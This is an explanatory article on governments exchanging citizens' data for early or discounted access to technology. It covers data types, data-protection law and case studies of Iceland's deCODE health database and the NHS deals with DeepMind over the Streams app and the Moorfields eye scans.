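# Governments That Trade Citizens' Data for Early Access to New Technology

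## What governments give and what they get

Some governments have let a company use records about their citizens, such as hospital files, and in return received a new technology sooner, more cheaply or on better terms than other buyers. Officials class these records as public-sector data, which includes anything a state or public body holds about people or the country, such as health records, tax files and weather measurements. Early access means getting a technology before others do, or getting a version that others cannot. A few of these deals state both sides of the exchange in one document. In others, a government shares data and also receives technology, but only critics or supporters link the two.

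Companies want the data partly because they are running short of it. The leading AI developers have already used much of the data that is easy to download, according to *The Data Crunch* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank. Many of the most valuable remaining datasets are proprietary, badly structured or hard to reach, and lawsuits by copyright holders have made even openly available data risky to use. FAI recommends that the US government open its own files to American developers. It also repeats an earlier proposal that US trade negotiators seek training data in deals with other countries, which would make the exchange official policy.

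*The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), lists several reasons for governments to share data, including better public services, research that informs policy, a stronger domestic AI industry and products aimed at particular social problems. It does not list preferential access to the finished product. An earlier OECD study with the same title lists ways to share data, including contracts, open data, public-private partnerships and data stewardships, in which a kind of trustee looks after the data and decides who may use it. Governments can't bargain with open data, because every company already has it.

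### The kinds of data

Aggregate data consists of counts and averages for groups, such as weekly asthma admissions in each district. A company can use it to test a product, by comparing districts that use the product with districts that do not, and to estimate how much the state might buy. Because it contains no records of individual people, it is poorly suited to training a model that makes predictions about them.

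De-identified data keeps a record for each person but leaves out names and other direct identifiers. Companies usually want this kind of data to train models. A model can learn from a few million such records which combinations of age, test results and earlier illness tend to come before a stroke. The company can then check the model against patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows.

People can sometimes be identified from data even after their names are removed. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, gives the example of a table of six hospital patients. Each row lists an age band, one of two London districts and the diagnosis, COVID-19. Four of the six rows are unique, two by age alone and two by age and district together. A unique row does not identify anyone by itself, but if the table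 covered the first week of admissions in part of south London, when young patients were rare, a reader might match the one patient in their twenties to a news story. The ICO calls separating one record from the rest "singling out", and matching records to other information "linkability". The best-known example is from 2006, when Netflix published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers and considered them anonymous. Researchers compared the ratings with the Internet Movie Database and found the records of known users, along with their apparent political preferences.

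How often people can be identified from health data is disputed. The charity UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers and gives researchers de-identified versions. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, by the researchers Rocher and Morley, points out that the *Guardian* picked out one volunteer's record using two easily known facts. A report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026) replies that this volunteer had cooperated, and that UK Biobank knows of nobody identified without cooperation in 14 years. But a person who traces a stranger's medical record has little reason to announce it, so the lack of known cases offers limited reassurance. The committee also concedes that research on the risk suffers from "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour".

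How sensitive a file is also depends on who holds it. The ICO explains that under British law, the same records can be personal data when held by a hospital, which keeps the key linking them to patients, and anonymous when held by a recipient with no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. So a government judging how sensitive its file will be has to ask what other information the company has or can buy.

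Identifiable data includes a name, patient number or anything else that points directly to a person. A company rarely needs this data to train a model, but does need it to sell the state a working service. For example, software can't remind patients of their appointments without data that identifies them.

Unlike all of these, usage data does not exist when the parties sign, so negotiators who are thinking about existing databases can easily forget it. It records how people use a product after deployment, such as the questions civil servants type into a chatbot and the answers they reject. A company can use it to find faults, train the next version and see what else the customer might pay for. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement*, a critique of cut-price AI deals with US federal agencies, raises the question of whether sensitive information will flow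 into the suppliers' systems and perhaps into the training of their models, but offers no evidence that this has happened.

### The kinds of access

In exchange for citizens' data, a company can promise a government priority access, which means supplying it before other buyers. The promise may or may not be enforceable. Priority access is worth most when supply is short, as with a new drug in an epidemic, and almost nothing if the company can serve every customer on the same day. Its value falls every day until the other buyers have the product too.

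A lower price is easier to value, at least when the deal is signed. The deals that Tech Policy Press criticises gave US agencies AI products from OpenAI and Anthropic for $1. Once staff rely on these products, what the agencies pay will depend on lock-in, which occurs when changing supplier costs so much that the customer stays.

Some governments want a restricted version of a product, with functions that the company keeps off general sale. They benefit because others don't have those functions, so the benefit lasts only as long as the company keeps withholding them.

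Government testing of a model before its release is also called early access, and is easy to confuse with the other arrangements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before the public could use them, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. The agency learns what a model can do and helps the developer make it more secure, but hospitals and tax offices don't get new tools from the testing.

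### Data stays out, access can stop

Unlike a barrel of oil, a dataset can be used by any number of firms at once, and another copy costs almost nothing to make, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes in criticising the slogan that data is the new oil. A government can therefore supply one company today and its competitor tomorrow, though it may not get the same price twice. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), a proposal for valuing data in company accounts, notes that each additional non-exclusive licence can reduce the value of those already granted. An exclusive licence avoids that problem, but the government then gives up later sales.

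Because data is easy to copy, it is also very hard to take back. UK Biobank has the best figures on this, although it is a charity, not a state body, and its volunteers had agreed to share their data. From 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified records under a contract that required them to delete the files when their project ended. UK Biobank reports that about 1,500 institutions had permission to download before the rules changed in 2024, and that about 700 have failed to confirm deletion. Those institutions must still delete the files, but the charity cannot tell whether they have done so without an audit.

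Since 2024 most researchers have had to work on UK Biobank's own online platform, so the charity could cut off access quickly when it found its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site in April 2026. According to *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026), at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, although the government believed that nobody had bought them. UK Biobank began shutting down the platform at 10:45 am on 23 April, and by 12:15 pm it was telling 28,582 researchers that they no longer had access.

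A platform does not fully prevent copying, though. The charity believes the people behind the listings took the data from the platform itself, which blocked ordinary downloads but let researchers export their results without any check for rows about individual people. UK Biobank also says that if a company trains a model on person-level records, there is "a reasonable prospect" that someone could later prompt the model into reproducing them. The company could therefore still hold some of the data after deleting every file it received.

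Access to technology, by contrast, can usually be withdrawn. When a government uses an AI model over the internet, the company that controls the servers, or the country where that company is based, can cut off access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises states without such models of their own to treat access as a strategic dependency. It says the exemptions for trusted partners that the United States improvised in June 2026 show how far the terms of access depend on diplomacy. Goods are harder to withdraw than services. Nobody can recall a drug after a patient has taken it, and a model that a ministry has downloaded to its own computers will keep running.

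The imbalance has a limit because data goes stale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that old observations can even make a model less accurate as the world changes. A government that supplies fresh records every month still has something to withhold in the second year, much more than one that handed over its whole archive on the first day.

### Controllers and processors

Data-protection law in Britain and the European Union distinguishes controllers from processors by who makes the decisions. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor acts only on a controller's instructions and has no purpose of its own. If two organisations jointly decide the purposes and means, they are joint controllers. An organisation that determines the purposes is a controller whatever the parties call it in their contract, according to the ICO's *A guide to controllers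 and processors*.

A company that only runs a hospital's booking system is a processor. If it also uses the bookings to train a product for other customers, it is likely to be a controller for that use, because it has chosen the purpose itself. One sign of a controller on the ICO's checklist is that the organisation gains commercially from the processing, apart from any fee for its services.

This matters because the law requires some protections in every deal with a processor. According to the ICO's *What does it mean if you are a controller*, the controller must have a binding contract or other legal act with the processor. Article 28 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data-protection statute, sets some of the terms. The processor must submit to audits and, when the service ends, delete or return the data as the controller chooses (*Chapter IV Controller and processor*). In a trade of data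 for access, the company often gets the right to use the data for its own purposes, which tends to make it a controller. It then has a controller's legal duties, but Article 28 does not require it to return the data, so a government that wants such a clause has to negotiate for it.

### Contracts and memoranda of understanding

Many agreements between governments and technology companies take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MoU). Imperial College London's advice to its staff describes an MoU as a statement of intent that is not legally binding. That is usually true, but the title alone does not make a document non-binding. The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)* says that the phrase has no specific meaning in English law, and that a document with the basic elements of a contract is a contract whatever it is called.

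An agreement's wording is a better guide than its title to whether it is binding. Some states avoid the title "memorandum of understanding" (MoU), and some use it for binding instruments as well. According to slides on the Council of Europe's website, treaties between states use the terms "parties", "shall" and "obligations", while non-binding texts use "participants", "will" and "commitments".

If a government releases data under a contract but receives access under a non-binding MoU, only the company has a promise it can enforce. A non-binding MoU also cannot by itself cover the transfer of personal data to a processor, because that requires a binding contract. So if a government has signed such an MoU, either no personal data has gone to a processor under the deal yet or a second document exists.

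That second document may be hard to find. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments choosing between the two, the details of government contracts for language models often stay secret for confidentiality or because the work is sensitive. Officials' wording can also make the arrangements less clear. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, representatives of Britain's technology ministry call their partnerships with AI suppliers "collaborations" rather than "procurement", saying they intend to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf.

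### Three tests for a barter

A deal is a barter if each side gives something because the other does. Signing agreements on the same day doesn't prove this, and neither does mentioning both data and technology in a press release.

The most direct evidence that a government traded data for early access is a written term linking the two, such as a clause under which the company supplies its product as long as it keeps receiving the records. A document that promises access in one paragraph and discusses data in another does not make one depend on the other. However, because so many contracts are unpublished, the lack of a link in the public text is weak evidence that none exists.

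A government that gave data might have received early access anyway. One way to check is to see whether similar countries that gave no data got the product later or paid more. The American testing agreements show that a government can get early access under reported terms that include no citizens' records. A $1 price also has a commercial explanation, since a supplier may accept a loss now to win a customer who pays later.

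If the company could have got the data elsewhere, the government probably got little for it. The availability of other sources determines the company's outside option, meaning what it gets if the negotiation fails. Opinions differ on how replaceable government data is. Rocher and Morley warn that if Britain cannot offer representative and comprehensive health datasets, developers "will look elsewhere", which assumes that suitable data exists elsewhere. FAI stresses how scarce good data has become. Both are arguing for a policy, Rocher and Morley for better privacy protection and FAI for opening federal data, and the answer surely varies from one dataset to the next.

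The tests can produce different results for the same deal. A contract may exchange hospital records for a product that the company was about to sell everywhere at the same price. The government would then have made a barter but got nothing extra for its data. Or a ministry may release records that exist nowhere else and, a month later, receive unusually good terms from the same company, with no written link between the two. The timing would be grounds for suspicion, but showing that a barter took place would require letters, minutes or testimony from someone present at the negotiations.

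## Iceland's health records and deCODE, 1998–2003

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament, the Alþingi, passed the Health Sector Database Act (No. 139/1998), which traded medical records for technology. It allowed the health minister to license a company to collect the whole population's records, covering about 280,000 people, in one database and to make money from it for up to 12 years. In return, the company had to pay for the database and leave the state able to run it afterwards. In January 2000 the minister gave the licence to deCODE genetics, a company registered in Delaware and based in Reykjavík, but deCODE never loaded any records into the database.

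The plan came from deCODE. Its co-founder Kári Stefánsson, a neurologist, wanted to find the genes behind common diseases by comparing the DNA of related Icelanders. Most Icelanders descend from a small group of medieval settlers and have family trees that go back centuries, though scientists dispute how genetically alike they are. If two distant cousins have the same disease and share only a short stretch of DNA, the gene responsible is probably in that stretch. deCODE could compile the family trees from public sources and ask volunteers for blood, but the medical histories were scattered among hospitals and clinics. According to Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement on the Health Sector Database Act*, Stefánsson took the idea to the health minister at the end of 1997 and drafted the first bill.

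### What the state was to get

The Act set out the exchange in its licence conditions, which the US National Institutes of Health's *Iceland's Research Resources* (2004) reprints in English. The licensee had to pay the whole cost of preparing the records and prepare them in a way that met each hospital's need for a standardised information system. The health ministry could have statistics from the database free of charge at any time, and the minister would get indefinite use of the software when the licence ran out. The licensee could not move the database abroad, transfer it or use it as security for a loan. Because these written conditions tied what each side gave to what it received, the arrangement was clearly a barter, and the technology Iceland received was the database itself.

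*At Least Give the Natives Glass Beads* (Potts, 2002) reports that deCODE agreed to pay 70 million krónur a year, about $700,000, plus 6% of its pre-tax profit up to a further 70 million. The fees therefore could not exceed about $1.4 million a year. Building the database would have cost far more, though it is unclear how much. Potts gives an estimate of 10.5 to 19.3 billion krónur and converts it to $10.5 to $19.3 million, but at the exchange rate in the same article it would be $106 to $194 million.

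The $172 million that deCODE raised on the stock market in the summer after it got the licence doesn't measure what the medical records alone were worth, so it can't be compared directly with Iceland's fees. Investors were also buying the family trees, the volunteers' DNA and a large research contract, and they were buying at the end of a technology boom.

deCODE's rights had grown along the way. In February 1998 Moran, a reporter for the trade newsletter *BioWorld Today*, wrote that the planned database would be open to licensees on a non-exclusive basis. Two years later deCODE held the only licence to build and run it. The health ministry told the National Institutes of Health that this gave deCODE no exclusive right to use the database, since other researchers could put questions to it. They would have had to go through deCODE, though, pay it a fee and accept aggregate data on groups of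 at least ten people.

### Free medicines from Roche

The best-known benefit for citizens, free medicines, was tied to a drug company contract rather than the Act. In February 1998, ten months before parliament voted, deCODE signed a five-year contract worth more than $200 million with the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche to look for genes behind up to 12 common diseases. Moran reported that Roche would supply Iceland with all medicines developed from the collaboration free of charge.

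The contract promises less than that. Under clause 8.6 of deCODE genetics' *Research Collaboration and Cross-License Agreement* (1998), Roche must supply its products free to "persons who are both citizens and residents of Iceland", in the quantities they need to prevent, diagnose or treat the diseases in the research programme. This excludes foreigners living in Iceland and Icelanders living abroad. The clause binds only Roche, so it also excludes the gene therapies that deCODE kept the right to develop itself.

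The promise also had a time limit. It applied only during the "Royalty Term", which starts with a product's first commercial sale and ends after a fixed number of years (redacted in the public copy of the contract) or when the last relevant patent claim lapses, whichever is later. So Icelanders would have paid nothing for a new drug during that term, but they had no right to early access before it went on sale.

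The free medicines were not, at least on paper, given in exchange for the medical records. The Icelandic state did not sign the contract, and the clause promising them does not mention the database. But the prime minister, Davíð Oddsson, welcomed the deal and promised that the government would do its best to help both companies, and the health minister introduced the database bill within two months. Politicians may well have had the medicines in mind when they voted on it.

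Stefánsson described the promise modestly, telling Willett of *BioWorld Today* in 2001 that he had asked Roche for an "at least symbolic gesture" towards the population and was surprised when the company agreed. Critics had accused him of throwing glass beads to the natives, an accusation he called "offensive and ridiculous". Roche and deCODE were then only starting to look for drugs, against two targets, so they had none to give away yet.

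### Presumed consent

The Act presumed that patients agreed. Anyone who wanted to keep all or some of their records out had to notify the Director General of Public Health, who had to comply. No data could enter the database for the first six months. Lewis reports in *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object* that about 9,000 people had opted out when that period ended on 17 June 1999. Potts puts the total at 20,200, about 7% of the population, by the end of September 2001.

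In its notes to the bill, as Potts summarises them, parliament defended this choice partly on cost. Asking every Icelander would be slow and expensive, fewer people would take part, and a less complete database would be harder to finance. Parliament also argued that nobody owns medical records in the ordinary sense, because they exist as a result of treatment. It assumed that European rules on consent did not apply if nobody could trace the data to a person.

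That assumption depended on the coding. Hospital staff were to replace each patient's national identity number with a one-way code, a string of symbols that no key can turn back into the number. Iceland's Data Protection Commission would then code the result again before deCODE received any data. But each patient had to get the same code every time so that deCODE could add this year's blood test to last year's. Anyone able to run the whole coding process could therefore feed in the national register and get a list matching names to codes. The second round of coding guarded against this because deCODE could not carry it out alone.

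### Doctors and Mannvernd

Stefánsson argued that researchers everywhere use records from ordinary medical care without asking each patient, and that most people would give up some privacy to improve medicine for their children. The project also promised skilled jobs in a country that depended mainly on fishing, and deCODE employed about 600 people by 2002. Potts cites polls showing 75% public support when the Act passed and 91% later.

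Many doctors opposed the project. One psychiatrist objected to hearing patients' troubles by day and sending them at night to "a third party that can sell it on the world market". Guðmundur Björnsson, a former head of the Icelandic Medical Association, said that doctors had offered to help deCODE get informed consent from every living Icelander, and that the company had refused. Gertz argues that the population was small enough to ask, and that if support was as wide as deCODE claimed, the company had little to fear from the answers. But even a popular project loses people who never return a consent form, and parliament wanted complete records.

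In October 1998 doctors and scientists founded a campaign group, Mannvernd, to fight the Act. It objected to deCODE's monopoly and the loss of confidentiality, and it kept a list of doctors who refused to take part. *Vikingarv på vidvanke?*, an article in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, reports that about a third of Iceland's practising doctors signed. Doctors could refuse because the Act required consent from the hospital or self-employed doctor holding the records, though not from patients. deCODE had to negotiate with each one, and Potts reports that only 19 institutions had signed agreements with it.

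In August 2001 the Medical Association agreed to drop its opposition. In return, deCODE agreed to delete a patient's records from the database if the patient later opted out. Some doctors still refused to take part.

Some defenders of the Act argued that the community had consented through its parliament. *Informed Democratic Consent?* (2004) rejects this, arguing that the procedure behind the Act was seriously flawed. Stefánsson's part in drafting the bill gives that criticism some support, although parliament revised the bill after months of public debate.

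### The daughter's case

Guðmundur Ingólfsson died in 1991, when his daughter Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir was a small child. In February 2000 her guardian asked the Director General of Public Health to keep her father's records out of the database. The office refused a year later, because the Act gave patients the right to opt out and did not mention their relatives. She sued, lost in the district court and appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 27 November 2003.

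In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court rejected part of Ragnhildur's case. It held that she could not opt out on her father's behalf, because under Icelandic law a person's rights end at death unless a statute provides otherwise. She could object on her own behalf, however, because someone might use his records to infer hereditary traits that she shared. The state brought no expert evidence to the contrary.

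The judges then considered whether the Act protected her privacy as Article 71 of the constitution requires. They held that if parliament allows medical records to be given to a company without explicit consent, it must do as much as it can to prevent anyone from tracing the records to particular people. They did not rule that such transfers are always unconstitutional.

The judges accepted that one-way coding could be practically unbreakable, but they were concerned about the information that would remain uncoded. The licence papers suggested that deCODE would receive a coded identity number and no names or exact addresses. But the Act did not exclude a patient's age, municipality, marital status, education or profession, and the judges thought that these details, combined with a diagnosis, might be enough to identify someone. The British regulator's table of six hospital patients has the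 same weakness, but this was in a country where many people know each other.

The Act was also vague about what questions users could ask and what the answers might reveal once deCODE had linked the records to family trees and genetic data. The state's lawyer assured the court that answers would contain only statistics. A ministerial regulation already limited answers to information about groups of people, but the judges wanted definite limits in the statute. They did not accept committee supervision or licence conditions as a substitute, because officials could change them.

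The court therefore let her keep her father's records out of the database. Its order did not annul the Act or cancel the licence, although Gertz says the legislation was found unconstitutional. Gertz also criticises the judges for writing only two sentences about consent, and says their argument about heredity might allow people to challenge the inclusion of a living parent's or a grandparent's records.

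The US Office for Human Research Protections had decided that studies using the Icelandic database would not count as research on human subjects, because researchers would see only aggregate data. Its decision concerned the data outside researchers would receive, whereas the Icelandic judges also considered the data deCODE would hold.

### Why the database stayed empty

The project was in trouble well before the judgment. The Supreme Court noted that nobody had begun compiling the database almost four years after the licence was granted, and that there was some doubt whether anyone would. IT World Canada's *Iceland's database tussle*, written three years after the licence, attributes the trouble to slow government approval, opposition from doctors and deCODE's financial problems. The ruling added a legal obstacle that only parliament could properly remove. Still, the National Institutes of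 Health reported in June 2004 that deCODE was working on security plans with the data-protection regulator and expected to have the database running within a year of approval.

deCODE could also manage without it. The company had persuaded about 80,000 Icelanders to give blood and health information for studies of particular diseases, with their informed consent. Using its volunteers' DNA it had already reported genes linked to stroke and schizophrenia. Its outside option was therefore good, and it had less reason to keep fighting over the state's records than the controversy suggested.

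### What became of the volunteers' data

The volunteers' collection kept growing, but deCODE ran out of money. In November 2009 it filed for bankruptcy in the United States and agreed to sell its Icelandic subsidiary, which carried out the genetic research, to the investment company Saga Investments, as Technology Networks reported. Discover's *Now For Sale at Fire Sale Prices* raised the question of what would happen to the volunteers' privacy. The 1998 Act forbade any transfer of the national database, which did not exist, but it did not cover the data deCODE held, which had been collected for research into particular diseases. A separate law on biobanks (stores of human tissue) let volunteers withdraw consent and have their samples destroyed, though the company could keep results that did not identify them.

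The American drug company Amgen bought deCODE in 2012. EBSCO's *Icelandic Genetic Database* puts the number of volunteers at more than 160,000 by the 2020s. deCODE had so many volunteers that it could estimate the DNA of relatives who had never volunteered. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Pioneering Icelandic Genetics Company Denied Approval for Data-Mining Plan* (2013) reports that the company proposed to do this for 280,000 Icelanders, living and dead, and to link the estimates to hospital records. Iceland's Data Protection Authority ruled on 28 May 2013 that the company must ask for consent first, as Yandell reported in *Nordic Gene Study Requires Consent*.

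## NHS hospitals, DeepMind and Sensyne Health

English hospitals have traded patient data through contracts with companies, whereas Iceland's parliament debated its exchange for months before voting. Patients in England have sometimes learned about the deals from the press. Each hospital trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals for the National Health Service (NHS), can sign its own agreement with a company. The Royal Free in London gave identifiable patient records to DeepMind, Google's British AI subsidiary, in return for a phone app. Moorfields Eye Hospital gave DeepMind eye scans in return for a promise of free software. Thirteen trusts signed with Sensyne Health, a British company that paid partly in its own shares.

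### The Royal Free's agreement with Google

In July 2015 doctors from the Royal Free NHS trust asked DeepMind, which had never provided a healthcare service, about building software with the trust's patient data, according to Powles and Hodson's *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). This led to Streams, an app that warned staff of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. An ordinary blood test can reveal the injury, but staff may not see the result in time. When a standard NHS formula flagged a result, Streams sent an alert and the patient's history to a clinician's phone. DeepMind and the trust both said that Streams used only this formula and no machine learning.

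Google UK and the trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. It covered about 1.6 million people who had attended the trust's hospitals, or whose blood its laboratories had tested, mostly in the previous five years. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in a later lawsuit, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the trust's computers generated a message for each event in a patient's care, such as an admission, an X-ray order or a test result, and some messages included notes typed by staff. DeepMind received the old messages in bulk in autumn 2015 and new ones through a live feed until September 2017. Many had nothing to do with kidneys, such as the records of broken bones that Powles and Hodson mention.

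Besides kidney alerts, the agreement allowed Google to build tools for diagnosis and decision support across a range of illnesses, and a platform called Patient Rescue that would offer data analysis to other hospitals. No clause ruled out machine learning, and in November 2015 a research ethics committee approved a DeepMind project to use it to predict kidney injury. Google later told the court that DeepMind had not pursued the project.

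DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. *New Scientist* revealed the scale in April.

It is hard to say whether the Royal Free's arrangement with DeepMind was a barter. The 2015 agreement did not discuss payment by either side. The nearest thing to a statement of terms is a non-binding, five-year memorandum of understanding from January 2016, which became public only after a freedom of information request. It records what each side hoped to get from the other. The Royal Free's reasons included "reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner", while DeepMind wanted somewhere to test its products and, above all, data for machine-learning research.

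It is also unclear whether the Royal Free trust received a discount in exchange for the records. The trust refused to disclose what it was paying for Streams because the terms were commercially sensitive, according to Business Insider's *The NHS refused to reveal how much it's paying Google's DeepMind*. The Royal Free did get the app first, but only by a few months. Streams went live there in February 2017, and a hospital in Somerset had it by that summer, according to *Hospital breached data protection rules for Google app trial*, from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS.

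### Direct care and implied consent

Under British medical guidance, patients are taken to agree to the sharing of their information for their own treatment, so a surgeon can pass a patient's notes to a nurse without asking for signed consent. This is known as implied consent for direct care, and the Royal Free relied on it for all 1.6 million people.

The trust said in a statement, quoted in Digital Health's *ICO 'aware' of Google DeepMind and Royal Free app concerns*, that IT companies routinely process patient data on the same basis and that more than 1,500 outside organisations had gone through similar NHS checks. The check was a self-assessment of computer security. Powles and Hodson point out that it did not cover whether a company should have the data at all.

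They also pointed out that, by the Royal Free's own figures, acute kidney injury affects more than one in six in-patients, which suggests that as many as five in six never needed the app. The records included people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the area's hospitals for good or had died. If a hospital may share everyone's records because anyone might fall ill one day, DeepMind could have held the records of every NHS patient.

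The trust's argument has some force for patients who might be admitted soon, since an alert is more useful if their history is ready. But Powles and Hodson describe a narrower design that would also have served these patients, in which the app fetches a patient's history only once the blood test arrives. They write that if the hospital's systems could not do this in 2015, the hospital should have improved them.

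Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 also lets an organisation apply for approval to share confidential records without consent when asking every patient is impractical, but the Royal Free did not apply.

Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, rejected the direct-care defence in December 2016. In her letter, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she wrote that developing a new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. She also did not believe that patients would reasonably have expected their data to be used this way, which implied consent requires.

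Royal Free London (2017) replied to Caldicott that it had used identifiable data only to test the Streams app before full deployment, as safety rules required, and not to develop it. Hospitals have to test software before relying on it, and made-up data may not expose every fault. Caldicott repeated her view in a second letter, which Sky News obtained, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017).

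### What the Information Commissioner found

The ICO, the data-protection regulator, announced on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. It found breaches of four of the Act's principles, each covered in Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017).

| Principle | What the ICO found |
|---|---|
| 1. Fair and lawful processing | The trust did not tell patients clearly how it would use their records, and it lacked a valid legal basis. |
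| 3. Data must not be excessive | The trust had not shown that testing the app required 1.6 million records. |
| 6. Respect for patients' rights | Patients did not know enough to use their legal right to object. |
| 7. Security and control of processors | The 2015 agreement did not do enough to keep DeepMind to the minimum data and to limited purposes. |

The regulator also criticised the trust for not assessing the privacy risks before the project began. Powles and Hodson found that the trust started an assessment in October 2015, nine days after signing the agreement, and that the assessment did not cover the historical records.

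The ICO agreed with Caldicott on direct care. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the ICO reasoned that someone who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected another organisation to use their records to test a phone app.

The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but did not. It made the trust sign an undertaking to assess privacy risks properly and commission an outside audit, and let Streams continue. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that later represented patients against Google, thought a fine near the maximum would have been the natural outcome. But the law allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and another firm, A&O Shearman, doubted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that this breach qualified.

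### Was DeepMind only a processor?

All of these findings were against the hospital. DeepMind replied the same day in a post by Suleyman and King (2017), *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. They stressed that the ICO had recognised DeepMind as a "data processor" acting on the trust's instructions throughout, which left the trust with the main legal responsibility. But they admitted that the 2015 agreement should have been much more detailed and that the company should have publicised its work from the start. They also wrote "We got that wrong" about building tools for clinicians without involving patients.

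Powles and Hodson had argued a few months earlier that DeepMind was probably a joint controller. It was deciding how to store, structure and test the data, using expertise the hospital lacked, and the agreement did not clearly require it to act only on the hospital's instructions.

Under the ICO's own guidance, commercial gain from processing data is a sign that an organisation is a controller, which makes the question harder for DeepMind. The company insisted that it had never used the Streams data for commercial purposes. Seven years later the Court of Appeal remarked that Google had taken and used large quantities of patient data "for its own commercial purposes". But the judges were not deciding who was a controller, and no court had tried the facts. They left open how many patients' records DeepMind had used in testing, which Google's witness put at 200 to 300, while the patients' lawyers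 claimed it was all 1.6 million.

The outside audit by the law firm Linklaters, published in May 2018, cleared the Royal Free of breaching confidentiality. Linklaters judged this by whether a clinician's conscience would be troubled. Caldicott objected in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that the test should be what patients reasonably expect. The audit also recommended ending the 2016 MoU, according to DeepMind (2018). The ICO closed the case in July 2019, satisfied that the trust had done what was required.

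### What Streams delivered

In November 2016 the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced their first agreement with a five-year contract, which they published with some redactions. Royal Free London's *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* forecast that Streams would free 500,000 hours of staff time a year for patient care. A few months after the launch, Suleyman and King of DeepMind, the supplier, reported that nurses were saving up to two hours a day.

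*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management in hospital emergency admissions* (Connell et al., 2019) compared emergency patients at the Royal Free before and after the launch of the Streams app, using a hospital without the app as a control. Staff recognised kidney injury sooner, but patients' kidney function did not recover significantly better than at the control hospital. The Royal Free introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol along with the app, so Streams alone may not explain the faster recognition.

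DeepMind's health team moved to Google in 2019. The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury in about November that year, less than three years after launch, and had stopped using the app entirely by 31 January 2023.

### The patients' lawsuit

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. He first relied on data-protection law, but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in a case about iPhone tracking, that each person would have to prove damage. He then sued for misuse of private information.

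English law lets one person sue on behalf of a group only if all its members have "the same interest". Both sides accepted that this required every member to have a realistic chance of winning, so the judges had to consider the weakest possible claimant. They imagined a patient who had visited the hospital once, about nothing sensitive, had suffered no distress, and had told everyone about the visit on social media. In their example, someone posts that they went to hospital with a suspected broken leg, which turned out to be bruised, and were given a painkiller. A person who had published those facts could hardly expect them to stay private.

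Because this imaginary patient would lose, the claim failed for everyone. The High Court threw it out in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. Prismall had sought damages for 1.6 million people at once, whereas Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir had won her case in Iceland by asking only to keep one man's records out of a database.

The ruling did not establish that the transfer was lawful. The judges disapproved of Google's use of newspaper interviews in which Prismall and another patient, hoping to help others, had discussed their treatment. They also noted that individual patients might still have valid claims if they were not out of time. But few people will pay to sue over losing control of the data from a routine blood test. The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers concluded in *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) that group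 actions of this kind are probably finished.

### Moorfields and the eye scans

DeepMind's work with Moorfields also began in July 2015, when one of the hospital's eye doctors asked whether machine learning could diagnose two common causes of sight loss. This time the purpose was research from the outset. The partners obtained research approvals and disclosed how much data the project involved when they announced it in July 2016. Moorfields removed identifying details before sharing about a million scans.

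Most of the results concerned optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces a three-dimensional image of the back of the eye. The researchers trained a system on thousands of old scans to find signs of disease and recommend how urgently a patient should see a specialist. They published their findings in *Nature Medicine* in August 2018. The system made the right recommendation 94% of the time across more than 50 eye diseases, about as often as leading experts, according to the Macular Society's *Artificial intelligence as good as top experts at detecting eye diseases* (2018).

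Moorfields was to have free use of the eventual product at all 30 of its hospitals and clinics for an initial five years. These sites see 300,000 patients a year, so the offer could have been valuable. But it applied only if clinical trials validated the technology, and DeepMind (2018) acknowledged that the research still had to be turned into a product and approved by regulators. Like the free medicines Roche promised Icelanders, the product did not exist yet. The offer also excluded every other NHS hospital and left open what Moorfields would pay after five years.

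The hospital did get a database of scans that it could let other researchers use, regardless of any trial or what happened to DeepMind's system. DeepMind had spent heavily on cleaning and labelling the scans. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Breakthrough in AI technology to improve care for patients*, the hospital owns the database, which by then was supporting nine other studies.

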